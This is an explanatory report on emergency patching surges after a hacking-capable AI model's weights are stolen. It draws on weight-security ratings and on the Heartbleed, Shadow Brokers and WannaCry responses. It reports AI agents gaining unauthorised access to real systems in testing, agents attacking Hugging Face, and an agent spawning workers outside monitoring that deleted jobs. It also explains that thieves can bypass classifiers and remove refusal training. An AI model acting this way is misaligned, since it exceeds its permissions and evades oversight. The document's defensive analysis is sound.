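# Emergency software patching after a hacking-capable AI model is stolen

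## A stolen hacking-capable model and the race to fix software first

Some AI models can now find security flaws in software, and an attacker who steals such a model can use it to look for flaws that nobody has repaired. The developer still has a copy after the theft, so defenders could use the same model to find the flaws that the thief could find and have the software's makers fix them first. A *surge* is a short, coordinated effort after a theft to find as many serious flaws as possible, fix them, and install the fixes before the thief exploits them.

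### What the thief takes

The valuable part of an AI model is its *weights*, which the Federation of American Scientists (2026) defines as "the learned numerical parameters that encode a model's capabilities". Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, but once it is trained, anyone with the weight files and enough suitable hardware can run it.

An ordinary customer sends requests to the developer's computers and never receives these files. The developer can read or refuse those requests, keep records of them, and close the customer's account. A thief runs the copy on his own machines, where the developer can't see his requests or switch the copy off. He can also duplicate it or pass it on.

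The developer's safeguards don't constrain the thief either, because many of them sit outside the weights. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released one model in two forms. The system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, describes Claude Fable 5 as the form for general use, with additional safeguards that block tasks in areas such as cybersecurity. Only invited organisations may use the other form, Claude Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in their classifiers, the separate programs that screen for forbidden work. Someone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5.

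In a later version of the card, Anthropic judged that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That is reassuring about customers who use the model through Anthropic's service, but a thief can run the model without the screening programs. Developers also train their models to decline harmful requests. This training is in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it by training the model further.

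AI models' hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, recorded a "striking leap" on many benchmarks, and the company's tests before release showed a similar jump in offensive cyber ability. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that the head of China's Ministry of State Security also saw a "disruptive upgrade", named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of it, and wrote that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in large numbers.

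Several accidents during testing gave an idea of how such models behave without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), the agents took more than 17,000 actions, which Hugging Face said no human attacker could manage.

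A thief might also steal a model better than any on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily internally in August 2026 and had no plans to release. If such a model were stolen, defenders outside the company would have no experience with it.

### How well developers guard the weights

The usual measure of a developer's security is a five-level scale from a report on securing model weights by RAND, a US research institute. Each level is defined by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who make a moderate, opportunistic attempt. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation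 by the most capable of those agencies.

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the leading AI companies stand "at or just below" level 3. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story, adds that the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3," as quoted by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, had given a slightly higher estimate, roughly level 3 for the frontier companies.

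According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's systems, and said that it deliberately publishes little about its security controls to avoid helping attackers. The objection is fair with regard to precision, since an outsider can hardly tell whether a company is exactly at level 3 or slightly below it.

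According to ai.rud.is's summary of the weight security appendix in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It treats sophisticated insiders, and states that string together flaws nobody else knows about, as out of scope. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher bar. The appendix lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the controls but blacked out those caveats in the public version, so readers cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

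Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats its security standard covered. A May 2025 amendment widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

Companies could protect their models better. RAND's Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has called for a rapid push to the top of the security scale. Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can access, which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be "required to do a lot more", as Mehta reports. Anthropic expects that stealing the weights will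 become comparatively more attractive as it closes easier routes to its models' abilities, such as through stricter identity checks on customers.

The International AI Safety Report identified no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and the press reports of December 2026 describe weak protection but no completed theft. A developer might not disclose a theft, or might not know about it.

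Distillation is a more common form of copying than stealing a model's weights. As Townsend (2026) explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, it means collecting a model's outputs and training a different model on them. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates civilian cyber defence in the United States, have accused China-based companies of doing this. The resulting imitation may be weaker than the original and may find different flaws. The case for a surge depends on attacker and defender having the same model, which happens only when the weights are stolen.

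### The proposal

Under the proposal, a developer that learns its model has been stolen gives trusted defenders access to the same model with its cyber safeguards off. These defenders are the developer's own staff, large software companies, government agencies, and the maintainers of widely used open-source programs (the people, often volunteers, who are responsible for them). They use the model, with as much computing power as they can get, to search for flaws in the software whose failure would do the most harm. The makers of that software set other work aside to write patches, and the organisations that run it install them at once. For any one flaw, the surge succeeds if the patch is installed before the thief has a working attack.

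Parts of this idea are already public. In August 2026 a group of AI companies, cloud providers, security firms, banks and others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter calling for "collective action". According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories saw "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", in which every organisation should fix its "highest-risk weaknesses". The Irish Times reports that they also argued for making AI widely available for defence. They were worried about hackers with AI tools in general, whereas a surge responds to the theft of one model and uses the developer's own copy of it.

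Anthropic applied similar reasoning to a planned release in Project Glasswing, which let chosen defenders search for software flaws with a new model before others could use it. This gave them a *head start*, meaning time to search before attackers had an equally good model. After a theft, defenders have a head start only if the thief is slow to use the model.

### Two paths from the same flaw

A *zero-day* is a software flaw with no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. An *n-day* is a flaw that is public or already fixed, but still open on machines that have not installed the fix. A surge has to turn zero-days into n-days and then close the n-days, which takes seven steps.

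1. Find. Defenders run the model over a program, and it produces a list of suspected flaws.
2. Triage. Someone checks that each suspected flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. False alarms cost as much attention at this stage as real flaws do.
3. Report. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder tells the software's maker privately and holds back publication until a fix is ready or a deadline passes. Ninety days is a common deadline, far too long for a surge.
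4. Write a fix. The maker or maintainer changes the program so that the flaw is gone.
5. Test. A hasty repair can break something that customers depend on, or close only half of the hole.
6. Release. The maker publishes a new version, usually together with an entry in *CVE*, the public numbering system for known software flaws. A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, and lets everyone be sure that they mean the same flaw.
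7. Install. Everyone who runs the program has to put the new version in place. For a phone this may happen overnight without the owner's noticing, whereas a hospital or a power station may have to schedule an interruption of service.

The model speeds up finding flaws more than any other step. It can help with triage and writing fixes, but the later steps depend on people and organisations with other work to do. In the spring of 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* reported a worry that firms with access to Mythos would find more flaws than they could soon handle. A surge would deliberately create that situation.

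The thief has fewer steps to complete than the defenders. He finds a flaw, confirms that it works, builds an attack and uses it. He doesn't have to tell anyone about the flaw or keep the program running properly for millions of other users. One serious flaw in a program his target runs may be all he needs, while the defenders have to deal with every flaw he might find.

The thief can also benefit from the defenders' work. A published fix shows where the flaw was, and a capable model can help an attacker work backwards from the fix. Releasing a fix therefore makes a machine easier to attack until its owner installs it. If defenders released a thousand fixes in a week, they would protect organisations that install quickly but reveal a thousand flaws to anyone who wants to attack the slower ones. The defenders could hold fixes back and release them together, but each day of delay gives the thief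 more time to find the same flaws unaided.

The defenders also have advantages. The developer knows how to get the best out of its model and probably has far more computing power to run it on. Commercial software makers have the source code of their products, which a thief usually lacks. Defenders can also choose where to look first, although they can only guess at the thief's targets.

### When the clock starts

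The race begins when the thief has a copy of the weights, but the developer may not learn of the theft until much later. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer depends on alarms to discover the theft. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic listed automatic detection of unusual access to weights, as well as decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders. The cap on outgoing data also helps with detection, because a large model's weights take up so much space that the cap slows the copying and gives the developer more time to notice it.

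An April 2026 incident gives some sense of how long a breach can go unnoticed, although no one took any weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, citing Anthropic's risk report, the company contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. By then the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks.

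The same report also describes an employee's AI agent that set other agents to work on a sensitive computing cluster, outside Anthropic's monitoring. The company found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. A thief who only copied files would cause no such damage to alert the company. If the thief were a spy, he would also have good reason to use the first vulnerabilities he found with the model sparingly, so that his attacks didn't reveal that he had it.

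Discovering the theft late hurts defenders in two ways. First, the thief has had time to search for vulnerabilities and may already be inside systems, where a new patch will not remove him. Second, the start of a patching surge could warn him that the developer has noticed the theft, which might prompt him to use his remaining zero-days while they still work.

No theft that would test a patching surge is publicly known to have happened, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. Much depends on *overlap*, the share of the flaws found by one searcher that another searcher also finds. If two searchers using the same model mostly find different flaws, defenders can work very fast and still leave the thief's discoveries unpatched. Where they find the same flaw, the outcome depends on whether maintainers can check and repair it before the thief has an attack ready. It also depends on how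 many machines then receive the repair and how many belong to the *unpatched remainder*, those still without it weeks, months or years after its release.

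## Heartbleed, 2014: fast fixes at the top and a long unpatched remainder

Researchers measured the response to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, in unusual detail. Their data cover the last steps of a surge, showing how fast organisations installed an urgent fix and how many still hadn't installed it years later. OpenSSL is an open-source library of ready-made code that other programs build in. Web servers use it to encrypt their connections with visitors (the "https" in a web address), and so do many mail servers, firewalls and other machines.

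Anyone who could connect to a vulnerable machine could read up to 64 kilobytes of its memory at a time. An attacker could repeat this until he had the secrets he wanted, according to *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT. Those secrets might include users' passwords and the keys that protected all the server's traffic. The attack left no trace, the Illawarra Mercury reported, so a site's owner could not check afterwards whether it had happened.

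The flaw spread widely because the two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, relied on OpenSSL. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) also identified 74 kinds of vulnerable devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls and security cameras. The flaw arrived in a version of OpenSSL released in March 2012, in a feature that was on by default although most websites had no use for it. Nobody reported the problem for two years, even though the code was public. Outside security reviewers and the automated checking tools of the time missed it, according to *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*, a Linux.com account of a talk by two project members.

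### Who knew before April 7

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw in March 2014. Google had a fix by March 21 and began installing it on its own servers, but it did not tell the OpenSSL team until April 1. Mark Cox of OpenSSL recalled that by then Google had "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", meaning they had to keep quiet until an agreed date. CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites, patched its servers on March 31, and its competitor Akamai did so on April 4. Facebook also had early warning. Amazon's cloud business, Yahoo, Twitter, Cisco and the makers of the Ubuntu operating system learned of the flaw only when the public did.

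Security specialists disagreed about Google's conduct. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, told the Illawarra Mercury that Google had been "very selfish" and should have gone to OpenSSL first. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought it reasonable for Google to fix its own servers before telling anyone, and said that 11 more days made little difference to a flaw that had existed for two years. Gray's argument depends on attackers not having already found the flaw, so it would be much weaker after the theft of a model that can find such flaws.

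The OpenSSL team planned a short, orderly release and agreed with Red Hat, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, to publish on April 9. On the morning of April 7, Red Hat wrote to the security teams of other Linux versions, gave no details, and invited them to ask for more. Some did not reply in time. A member of the team at Debian, another version of Linux, admitted this on the mailing list hosted by Openwall (2014), adding that two days' notice was tight but Debian would probably have managed.

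It did not get the two days, because someone else had found the flaw. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it on April 3 while working on its own testing tools and told Finland's national cyber security centre the same day. Eronen (2014), who worked at the centre, wrote to the same mailing list that the centre confirmed the flaw within hours, then spent a couple of days writing a technical report and preparing to coordinate the response. It contacted OpenSSL on April 7. Seifried (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, gave Red Hat's understanding that the OpenSSL team thought criminals had probably found the flaw too, since two groups had found it independently, and so published the fix that day.

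Eronen thought this was a mistake. He told the Illawarra Mercury that OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret for longer so that more websites could patch first, though he accepted that telling more people makes a leak more likely. Gray said that, in his experience, groups that receive advance warnings "always leak like sieves". As a compromise, Eronen suggested telling companies that something major would come out on a certain day and that they should have staff ready, without saying what it was. A surge could do the same. After a theft, the reasoning that ended the Heartbleed embargo would apply from the first day, since the defenders would already know that an attacker could find the same flaws.

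### How quickly the web patched

Durumeric and colleagues began scanning on April 9, about 48 hours after disclosure. They tested the million most popular websites, as ranked by the company Alexa, and repeated random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. Their test detected vulnerable servers without reading private memory, but the scanner recorded a server as safe if it took too long to answer. Comparing repeated scans, they estimated that this error hid between 6.5% and 10.5% of hosts, so their counts of vulnerable machines are somewhat low.

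Many sites had already patched by the time researchers began scanning, so they had to estimate indirectly what share had been vulnerable at first. In their first scan, 60% of the popular sites with encryption still had the relevant feature, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. This gives an upper bound of 0.60 × 0.91, or about 55%, which assumes that all of those sites had been vulnerable. For a lower bound, they used older survey data on two other features that OpenSSL had introduced in the same version. Of the surveyed sites, 32.6% supported at least one of these features, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software, which gives about 24%. They also found that at least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable.

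The largest sites fixed the flaw quickly. An independent scan 22 hours after disclosure found only five of the top 100 still vulnerable, and within 48 hours none of the top 500 were. Two days after disclosure, 11.5% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable, along with about 2 million servers across the internet. By June 4, that share of the top million had fallen to 3.1%. Most of the improvement came in the first two weeks, and then patching almost stopped.

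Ten networks, mostly those of web hosting and cloud companies, held 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 8.6% of all encrypted servers. Between April 22 and 23, the share of servers across the internet that were vulnerable dropped from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because several of these companies patched in bulk. A surge coordinator with little time should find such companies first, since one phone call might get tens of thousands of machines patched.

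The researchers also looked for attacks before April 7, using full recordings of network traffic from three research institutions in California and from a *honeypot*, a machine set up to attract attackers. The recordings covered early 2014 and parts of 2012 and 2013. They contained no attempt to use Heartbleed before its disclosure, so it is unlikely that anyone was sweeping the internet for vulnerable servers in those months. The recordings are only weak evidence against a careful spy, who would attack a few chosen targets and have no reason to touch these four networks. Bloomberg reported that the National Security Agency had known of the flaw for about two years, which the agency denied.

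The first attack in the recordings came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure. By the end of April, the researchers had counted 5,948 attempts from 692 machines, but two-thirds of the attempts came from a single public service that tested servers for the flaw. On April 8, the day after disclosure, attackers stole the social insurance numbers of 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency. At 22 hours, when the first recorded attack was under way, 630 of the 10,000 most popular sites were still vulnerable. Even the fastest patching was only about as fast as the attackers of 2014, who had to build their tools without help from a capable AI model.

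### Why patching was not enough

The patch stopped further leaks but didn't protect sites whose secrets had already leaked. Each encrypted site has a secret key and a *certificate*, a digital document tied to that key that browsers use to verify the site's identity. A thief with the key can impersonate the site, and in many cases decrypt traffic he recorded earlier, even after the site has patched. To be safe, an operator had to install the patch, make a new key, get a new certificate for it and have the old certificate revoked so that browsers would stop accepting it. CloudFlare tested whether keys could be stolen through Heartbleed by setting up a server and inviting people to try, and at least two researchers had succeeded by April 12.

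Most operators patched their software but did not replace their keys. Of the popular sites that Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable on April 9, 73% had patched a month later, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the old secret key, so the new certificate gained them nothing. Fewer than 9% of the vulnerable sites therefore had a new key after a month. Only 19% of the sites that replaced a certificate revoked the old one.

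These figures describe the slower operators, because the most careful ones had probably patched and replaced their certificates before the first scan. Of all encrypted sites in the top million, including those that were never vulnerable, 23% replaced their certificates between April 9 and April 30. Revocation was also expensive. CloudFlare estimated that distributing its list of revoked certificates would cost about $400,000 a month in network traffic.

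A year later, 74% of affected large companies had not completed every step, according to a count by Venafi, a company that sells certificate management (Hackett, 2015). Robert Graham of the security firm Errata Security thought Venafi exaggerated the risk and pointed out that it stood to gain from the alarm. In ITPro's *Have we done enough to battle Heartbleed flaw?* he argued that most companies had patched before anyone stole their certificates. He may well be right, but few companies could know whether they had patched in time. In August 2014 it emerged that attackers had used Heartbleed to steal keys from Community Health Systems, a US hospital chain, about a week after disclosure, and then took 4.5 million patient records.

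Patching would likewise not remove a model thief who was already inside a system. Organisations would also have to look for intruders and replace secrets such as keys and passwords. Judging by the Heartbleed figures, only a minority would probably do more than patch.

### An experiment in telling operators directly

Three weeks after disclosure, when patching had almost stopped, Durumeric and colleagues decided to write to the operators of machines that were still vulnerable. A scan on April 24 had found 588,686 vulnerable hosts. The researchers left out printers, cameras and similar devices, which made up 56% of the total, because their owners often had no fix to install. For the rest, they looked up each network's public address for reporting abuse, which gave them 4,648 contacts.

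They divided the contacts at random into two groups. Group A received an email on April 28 with a list of its vulnerable machines, an explanation of the flaw and a link to a guide for repairing the damage. Group B received the same email on May 7 and served as the control group until then.

| Time after Group A's email | Group A contacts that had begun patching | Group B contacts that had begun patching |
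|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

After eight days, the share of contacts who had patched was 12.7 percentage points higher in the notified group, a relative increase of 47%. A gap that large between groups of more than 2,000 is very unlikely to be due to chance, which makes the experiment the best evidence that a coordinator can speed up installation. The email was cheap to send, and it came from university researchers with no authority over the recipients.

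The researchers counted a contact as having reacted if it patched at least one machine on its list, so a hosting company that fixed one server out of a thousand counted as a success. The share of contacts that had reacted levelled off at about 57% in both groups, so more than four in ten had not patched a single listed machine some weeks after the email. The experiment also covered only operators who still had vulnerable machines three weeks after the disclosure of a very famous flaw. Nobody knows how well the same email would have worked on the first day, or for an obscure flaw.

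The useful part of the email seems to have been its list of machines. All seventeen recipients who answered a short survey had known about Heartbleed and had already taken some action, but they said they had missed the listed machines or did not control them directly. Many of the addresses were also bad. Of the 514 contacts in Group A that sent any reply, 258 returned only a delivery failure. A surge coordinator would want working contact details ready before a theft, and a way to test from outside which machines are vulnerable.

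### The unpatched remainder

Errata Security ran its own scans to count machines that were still vulnerable, as TechRadar reported in *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers*. *Roughly 200,000 Devices still affected by the Heartbleed vulnerability* (Paganini, 2017) and *Heartbleed, BlueKeep and other vulnerabilities that didn't disappear* (Kopriva, 2020) report later counts from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

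| Date | Still vulnerable | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 600,000 | Errata Security |
| May 2014 | about 320,000 | Errata Security |
| November 2015 | 238,000 | Shodan |
| March 2016 | 237,539 | Shodan |
| January 2017 | about 200,000 | Shodan |
| July 2019 | 91,063 | Shodan |
| November 2020 | 204,878 | Shodan |

These numbers are rough. Errata's first count was less than a third of the 2 million that Durumeric and colleagues estimated for the same week. Errata also warned that its May count might be too low, because firewalls and a congested connection could have hidden some servers from the scan. The apparent doubling between 2019 and 2020 probably reflects a change in how Shodan counted, since 100,000 owners are unlikely to have gone back to a flawed version. Kopriva warned that Shodan's results are not fully accurate, although most of those he checked by hand were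 right. More than six years after the fix, the number of vulnerable machines was probably still at least in the high tens of thousands.

Some of the machines left unpatched matter more than others. CERT.at (2017), Austria's computer emergency team, found that a single server hosted about half of the vulnerable websites under the country's .at ending, and that a local company used it for unused web addresses. The next server only announced that addresses were for sale. Connected devices are more serious, because a forgotten firewall or camera can give an attacker a way into a network that is otherwise up to date. Graham told Vice six months after disclosure that most of the remaining vulnerable machines were such devices rather than web servers.

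### Money and people for OpenSSL

Before Heartbleed, the software that protected much of the world's web traffic received about $2,000 a year in donations. Two main developers did most of the work and took consulting jobs to earn a living. Nearly 1,500 reported problems had yet to be addressed, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020).

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. It soon raised $5.4 million from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*. The fund paid for a security audit and for two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the OpenSSL project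 had 15 members.

The extra people found 91 flaws between 2014 and 2016 by Walden's count, or about 30 a year, up from about four a year before Heartbleed. All but five were in code written before Heartbleed, so attackers could already have found them. Walden concludes that a short list of known flaws may only mean that few people have looked for them. Defenders in a surge should expect the same of other neglected programs, and could find dozens of flaws in each when they first run a capable model over it.

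The money took time to have an effect. The large-scale clean-up of the code began in February 2015, ten months after the disclosure, because the project first had to recruit people, agree on rules and plan the work. OpenSSL (2023) described the fund as a short-term measure and explained that since 2020 the project had been funded mainly by support contracts, which by then paid for eight full-time consultants. Help that arrives only after a model is stolen would come too late for a surge lasting weeks, so maintainers would need the staff beforehand.

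### How much a surge could borrow

Heartbleed was easy to fix. The repair was a small change that made the software ignore improper requests, and Google had it ready on March 21, 17 days before the public release. A model that wrote fixes instantly would have saved almost no time after that date, because the delay came from deciding whom to tell and waiting for thousands of organisations to act. A model could have made a large difference by finding the flaw earlier, during the two years when nobody knew of it.

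Operators could also tell fairly easily whether they were affected, because OpenSSL was a well-known component and anyone could test a server for the flaw from outside. The notification experiment would have been impossible without such a test. Many flaws can't be tested for this way, and Log4Shell in 2021 was much harder to find because the flawed component was built into other products.

Heartbleed also had a name, a logo and its own website, and in a survey that April, 60% of American adults had heard of it. A surge would produce hundreds or thousands of flaws, and few of them could get that much publicity. Bundling fixes would help, because operators install whole releases. According to Walden's figures, the version of OpenSSL in use at the time of Heartbleed had 127 known flaws over its lifetime but only 22 releases, or about six flaws per release. Defenders could put far more than six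 fixes into one emergency release, but an organisation that runs software from 200 makers may still have 200 releases to test and install.

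## Stolen hacking tools: the NSA's exploits in 2017 and FireEye's tools in 2020

Honest researchers happened to find the Heartbleed flaw. In two later cases, a thief stole a set of hacking tools and their owner tried to make them useless, as a surge would. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications, lost *exploits*, working attacks that each take advantage of a particular software flaw. It seems to have warned one software maker privately. FireEye, an American security company, lost the tools it used to test its customers' defences, and it warned the public.

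### The NSA's first response was to watch

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published online a first batch of NSA tools for attacking products from Cisco, Fortinet and other network equipment makers. The NSA had apparently known for about three years that outsiders might have the tools. According to Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), a Reuters story, investigators' main theory was that an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. That person admitted the mistake soon afterwards.

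The NSA did not warn the equipment makers. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, saw no use against American or allied targets, and so did not feel obliged to say anything. The makers released fixes only after the Shadow Brokers had published the tools. This account comes from unnamed people close to the investigation, and the NSA declined to comment.

Watching might have shown which targets rival spies were interested in, and it let the NSA keep using the tools. The digital rights group EFF (2016) criticised the agency for keeping the flaws from the makers, and Lawfare's *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* also faulted its reasoning. Sensors can only detect attacks that pass them, so they detect nothing while a thief saves his tools for later. A developer that had lost a model would learn even less by watching, because it would not know what the thief's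 attacks looked like.

### The private warning to Microsoft

In early January 2017 the Shadow Brokers listed a set of Windows tools. SecurityWeek's *US-CERT Issues Warning After Hackers Offer SMB Zero-Day* reported that the group also offered to sell what it claimed was a zero-day in SMB, the Windows service for sharing files over a network. The blog emptywheel (2017) pointed out that this gave the NSA at least 96 days to warn Microsoft before the tools became public.

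No fix existed yet, but US-CERT published temporary advice on January 16, preserved as CISA's *SMB Security Best Practices* (2017). US-CERT suggested that organisations switch off the oldest version of the SMB file-sharing service and block all versions at the edge of their networks, but cautioned that doing so could cut people off from shared files.

Microsoft delayed its regular February fixes. On March 14 it released MS17-010, an update for every version of Windows it still supported. The update fixed the flaws behind four of the NSA's exploits. The most famous, EternalBlue, let an attacker take over a Windows machine across a network without anyone at that machine opening a file. CISA's *Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability* (2017), a US-CERT notice published two days after the update, warned users that an attacker could take control of their systems and encouraged them to install it. The notice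 did not mention a theft, but it referred readers to the January advice.

It is not publicly known who told Microsoft about the flaws. Microsoft normally thanks the people who report flaws, but it named nobody for this update. It told Engadget (2017) that it may leave out a name when an employee found the flaw or when the finder asks not to be named. Nextgov's *Microsoft says it's all patched up* (2017) reported that on April 14, the day the tools became public, Microsoft said nobody except reporters had contacted it about the material the Shadow Brokers released.

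A month later The Washington Post, citing unnamed officials, reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, and that this warning led to the March update. Goodin summarised this account in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* and added that the same officials had failed to tell the outside world how severe the flaw was. By then the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

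Microsoft's April statement does not rule out such a warning, since the NSA could have reported the flaws before the Shadow Brokers released anything and without mentioning the group. The timing of the update and the missing name are also consistent with one. The NSA probably warned Microsoft, but the date is not public. If the January list prompted the warning, Microsoft had at most about nine weeks to write, test and release the fixes.

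### Publication, and a month to install the fix

On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published the Windows tools. Microsoft checked twelve of the exploits against its records that day. It reported in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) that it had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, four with the March update and one before the release of Windows Vista, about a decade earlier. The other three worked only on products it no longer supported. If the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in January, every ordinary Windows machine would have been open to EternalBlue, with no fix available. If Microsoft was warned about the flaw, the warning allowed it to release a fix before the exploit became public.

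Many people had not installed the update, and attackers needed little skill to use the published tools. Within days, attackers were planting DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the NSA's collection, on machines around the world. Robert Graham, whose scans had tracked Heartbleed, found about 41,000 infected machines a week after publication, according to The Register (2017). Synopsys reported that the scanning company Binary Edge counted 106,410 on April 21 and 183,107 three days later. The counts differ, but they all show that attackers exploited an n-day in bulk within two weeks.

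WannaCry followed on May 12, which was 59 days after the fix and 28 days after the publication. It was *ransomware*, a program that locks a computer and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread between computers. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a paper on the costs of software failures, reports more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries and around $4 billion in damage.

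Most of the victims could have installed the fix for free. The security ratings firm BitSight studied 160,000 infected computers and found that 67% ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, without the latest updates, according to The Washington Times (2017). Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* describes extra help for users of older, unsupported systems, which the company decided on only after the attack had begun.

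On June 27, 105 days after the fix, a second program called NotPetya used EternalBlue. *Software is infrastructure* puts its damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya could also spread inside a network in other ways, so missing updates do not account for all the damage. The New York Times, quoted in Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* (2020), put the cost of all North Korean and Russian attacks using the NSA's stolen tools at more than $10 billion. Such totals are rough. The British health department, for example, did not know what WannaCry had cost its hospitals.

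Several people counted the machines that an attacker could still reach directly from the internet. The researcher Dan Tentler said in Threatpost's *NSA's DoublePulsar Kernel Exploit In Use Internet-Wide* that the 62,000 to 65,000 infections he had found amounted to 3.1% of vulnerable machines, which implies a total of about 2 million in April 2017. Later counts come from Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure*, Pindrop, and Kopriva's *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (2022).

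| Date | Machines still open | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | about 2 million | calculated from Tentler's figures |
| June 2017 | 91,081 | Shodan |
| July 2017 | more than 50,000 | users of one scanning tool, via Pindrop |
| July 2022 | 5,565 | Shodan, via Kopriva |

The April figure is probably much too high, because Shodan found only 2.3 million machines offering the file-sharing service to the internet, patched or not. The July 2017 figure covers only the addresses that people chose to test, and some of the machines in the 2022 count are decoys. None of the counts includes the many computers behind firewalls, which WannaCry could reach once it had infected a machine on the same network.

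### What happened to the fix inside the NHS

The National Audit Office examined how England's National Health Service handled the March update. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's shared computer services, sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch. The health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and none had passed. It could not order them to improve.

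WannaCry disrupted at least 80 trusts. It locked 34 of them out of computers. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, for instance because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England estimated that the attack caused more than 19,000 appointments to be cancelled. On the first evening, a security researcher found and activated a *kill switch*, a feature that stopped the program locking computers. The damage would otherwise have been greater.

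All the infected NHS organisations had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which a fix was available. NHS Digital told the auditors that proper firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched organisations. US-CERT had recommended using firewalls to block the service in January, two months before a patch was available. After a model theft, similar temporary measures could protect machines while software makers work on a fix, though some services would be lost.

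The health department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never rehearsed it locally. Trusts did not know whom to call, and some reported the attack to the local police. Many could not use email, so staff exchanged information over WhatsApp on their own phones. An emergency patching effort would have the same problem if it sent its instructions through the systems under attack.

### FireEye tells everyone

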